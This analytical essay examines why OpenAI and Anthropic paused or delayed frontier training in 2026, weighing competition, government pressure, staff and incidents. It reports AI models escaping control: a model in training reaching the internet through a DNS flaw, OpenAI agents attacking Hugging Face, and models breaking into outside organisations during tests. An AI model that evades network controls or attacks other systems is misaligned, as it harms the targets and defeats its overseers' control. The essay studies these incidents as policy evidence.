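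A smaller contract, worth only 2, has a less obvious effect. The companies still do best if both keep the safeguard, but each now has to be more than 75 per cent sure that the other will keep it, up from 40 per cent. A company that was 60 per cent sure would have kept the safeguard before the offer but would drop it afterwards. It could truthfully say that it feared its rival, and an observer might blame competition alone, even though the government's offer changed the company's decision.

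Even a government's announcement that it will not regulate can matter, because it gives each company a reason to expect the other to take less care, though it changes none of the numbers in the table.

The Pentagon rewarded suppliers that accepted its demand for "all lawful uses" and penalized the one that refused. The example can explain why Anthropic kept two bans after its rivals had signed only if the company valued those bans for their own sake. Companies differ in how much they will give up for a safeguard, but the table assumes that they are identical.

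### OpenAI's pauses

When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, one of its executives said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Yet by December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed down on its own, at least briefly.

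| Company and date | What it stopped or delayed | Reason it gave | When work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Work on its Astra model, some training for deployment, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Astra's possible hacking ability and a wider tightening of standards | Two weeks for the deployment training; otherwise when the work met stricter security rules |
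| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work after a model got past network controls | After 11 days |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pre-training of its next model | Better security and alignment | January 2027 at the earliest |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Pre-training is the earlier stage, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend.

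OpenAI imposed its first restrictions after the July attack on Hugging Face, pausing some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in its model Astra. It then paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter controls. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers would have to wait "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

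The Preparedness Framework probably contributed to the August pause. It required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking ability until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI restricted Astra before it was sure the model had reached that level, slightly earlier than the framework required. This is good evidence that a voluntary commitment can restrain a company even when restraint puts it at a disadvantage, though the framework leaves the final decision to OpenAI's leadership. The pause was also short, as OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September.

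The September pause had a more specific cause. On 20 September a model in training gained limited access to the internet by using a flaw in how OpenAI set up DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's own account. Around the same time, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits in internal tests.

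OpenAI told reporters in August that its new measures were not solely a response to Hugging Face, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company also cited a general tightening as its models grew more capable. Both explanations are plausible, because the same kind of escape is more dangerous with a more capable model. Under both explanations, OpenAI was responding to evidence about its models rather than to a demand from officials.

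### Staff, public opinion and regulators

OpenAI's employees may have added to the pressure. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links the company's caution to resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers, as well as to the escapes. Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which summarised a Bloomberg report. The two-company example would predict this kind of conditional promise, but nine days after the report OpenAI stopped its most advanced training without waiting for anyone.

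A few days after the meeting, Altman said the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)). Such confidence matters to customers, voters and legislators, so his remark does not show whether he was more worried about public opinion or regulation.

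Siddiqui also notes that OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT tier. Pausing some training might have freed computers to serve existing customers, which would have made caution less damaging to OpenAI's business. There is no evidence that the shortage was the reason for either pause.

The order of events counts against a direct government demand. OpenAI announced its August restrictions before the European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It stopped training in September, before the companies signed the White House Accord nine days after the escape. Officials could have applied pressure in private, and the Commission had been able to fine companies since 2 August, so OpenAI may have wanted to act before a regulator did. But no known document shows an official asking for either pause.

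Government influence is easier to see in what OpenAI did next. In November it gave four outside organisations access to its models and internal systems, and wrote that this would "support our commitments" under the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reads this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. The wording is weaker than that, since OpenAI also mentioned its years of work with outside evaluators. In September, before the Accord, Amodei had already committed Anthropic to giving evaluators similar access, so OpenAI had reason to match a competitor as well as to keep its promise to the president.

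### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November. The delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic may extend it if security and alignment have not improved enough, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company also delayed full internal use of another advanced model to allow more testing.

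Amodei said the delay was not a response to any particular incident (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Incidents had still shaped his general view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wrote that every leading developer should act as if that attack had happened to it. Anthropic's own models had broken into outside organisations during tests, and in August the company said it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

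The decision to delay seems to be older than the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it had "recently" delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month to protect the model better against theft. If the quotation is accurate, neither the Commission's further questions of 6 November nor California's lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November can have caused the delay, but the Accord and the earlier European inquiries might have influenced it.

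It is hard to tell how much the delay will hurt Anthropic. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Six weeks could therefore be a large part of a lead. Anthropic's prospectus warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors. But the company's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement. The blog Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The blog also objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original start date or see when training begins. It accepts that the company probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

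Competition may even have encouraged Anthropic to be careful. Amodei argues that companies can compete on safety in a "Race to the Top", though he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This could explain some of the pressure from staff. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to stay near the front to lead a race to the top, and that doing so also pushes rivals to build more powerful models sooner. He adds that applicants may praise Anthropic's safety practices just to get hired.

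### Decisions that may not last

Most of these steps are one-time decisions rather than commitments. Anthropic's delay covers one training run, and the company decides when its safeguards are ready. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the delay, and the latest known version would not require another in the same circumstances. OpenAI's September pause ended after 11 days, and the company is not known to have promised to stop again after a similar escape.

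Anthropic came closer to a lasting rule with a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Security and safety research can continue. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, so Anthropic may drop it.

He also wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days after a large advance. The difference between that and 14 days is only a rough sign of how much caution Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone, because a company can ask for a strict law that it doesn't expect to pass, and a first trial might be short for practical reasons.

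OpenAI has made changes to its systems that will be harder to reverse than a pause. Its training environments for advanced models no longer have live internet access, and a new tool can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家. OpenAI has been more tentative about written rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star", and says a framework to codify the practice is still in progress.

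Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November that all leading developers prove they have adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability. The levels would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies. InfoCom also notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Until the companies settle these questions, each will have to guess what its rivals are doing.

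### Where the causes cannot be separated

Competition explains why companies make their promises conditional, but it does not explain the timing of the 2026 pauses. OpenAI had strong rivals before and after July, and the same administration was in office throughout. The difference was new evidence that its models could escape and attack other systems, so incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses, though staff and expected regulation may also have contributed. The relative importance of the causes is much less clear for Anthropic's delay, because the company denies any specific trigger and several kinds of pressure had built up by October.

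Scientific uncertainty is even harder to isolate as a cause, since companies have used it to justify both stricter and looser rules. In August OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. In February Anthropic had cited unclear test results when it loosened its policy. OpenAI could add controls to one model and carry on within weeks, whereas Anthropic feared a much longer stop. Uncertainty therefore seems to lead to caution more easily when a company loses little by being cautious, and how much it loses depends largely on competition.

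Government pressure and competition overlap most when the government is the customer. OpenAI, Google and xAI compete for the Pentagon's business, so a company that loosens its terms may be responding to both its rivals and the buyer. Governments also affect what companies expect of one another. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between developers are legally difficult and need government support, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "government interventions that shift incentives". If Amodei and OpenAI are right, some of the apparent effects of competition are also effects of governments leaving the rules to the companies.

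OpenAI's rewritten Preparedness Framework should provide better evidence. If the company makes its 2026 practices mandatory and removes the competitor clause, the summer's accidents will have outweighed its fear of less careful rivals. If it keeps the clause, its new safeguards will still depend partly on what those rivals do.
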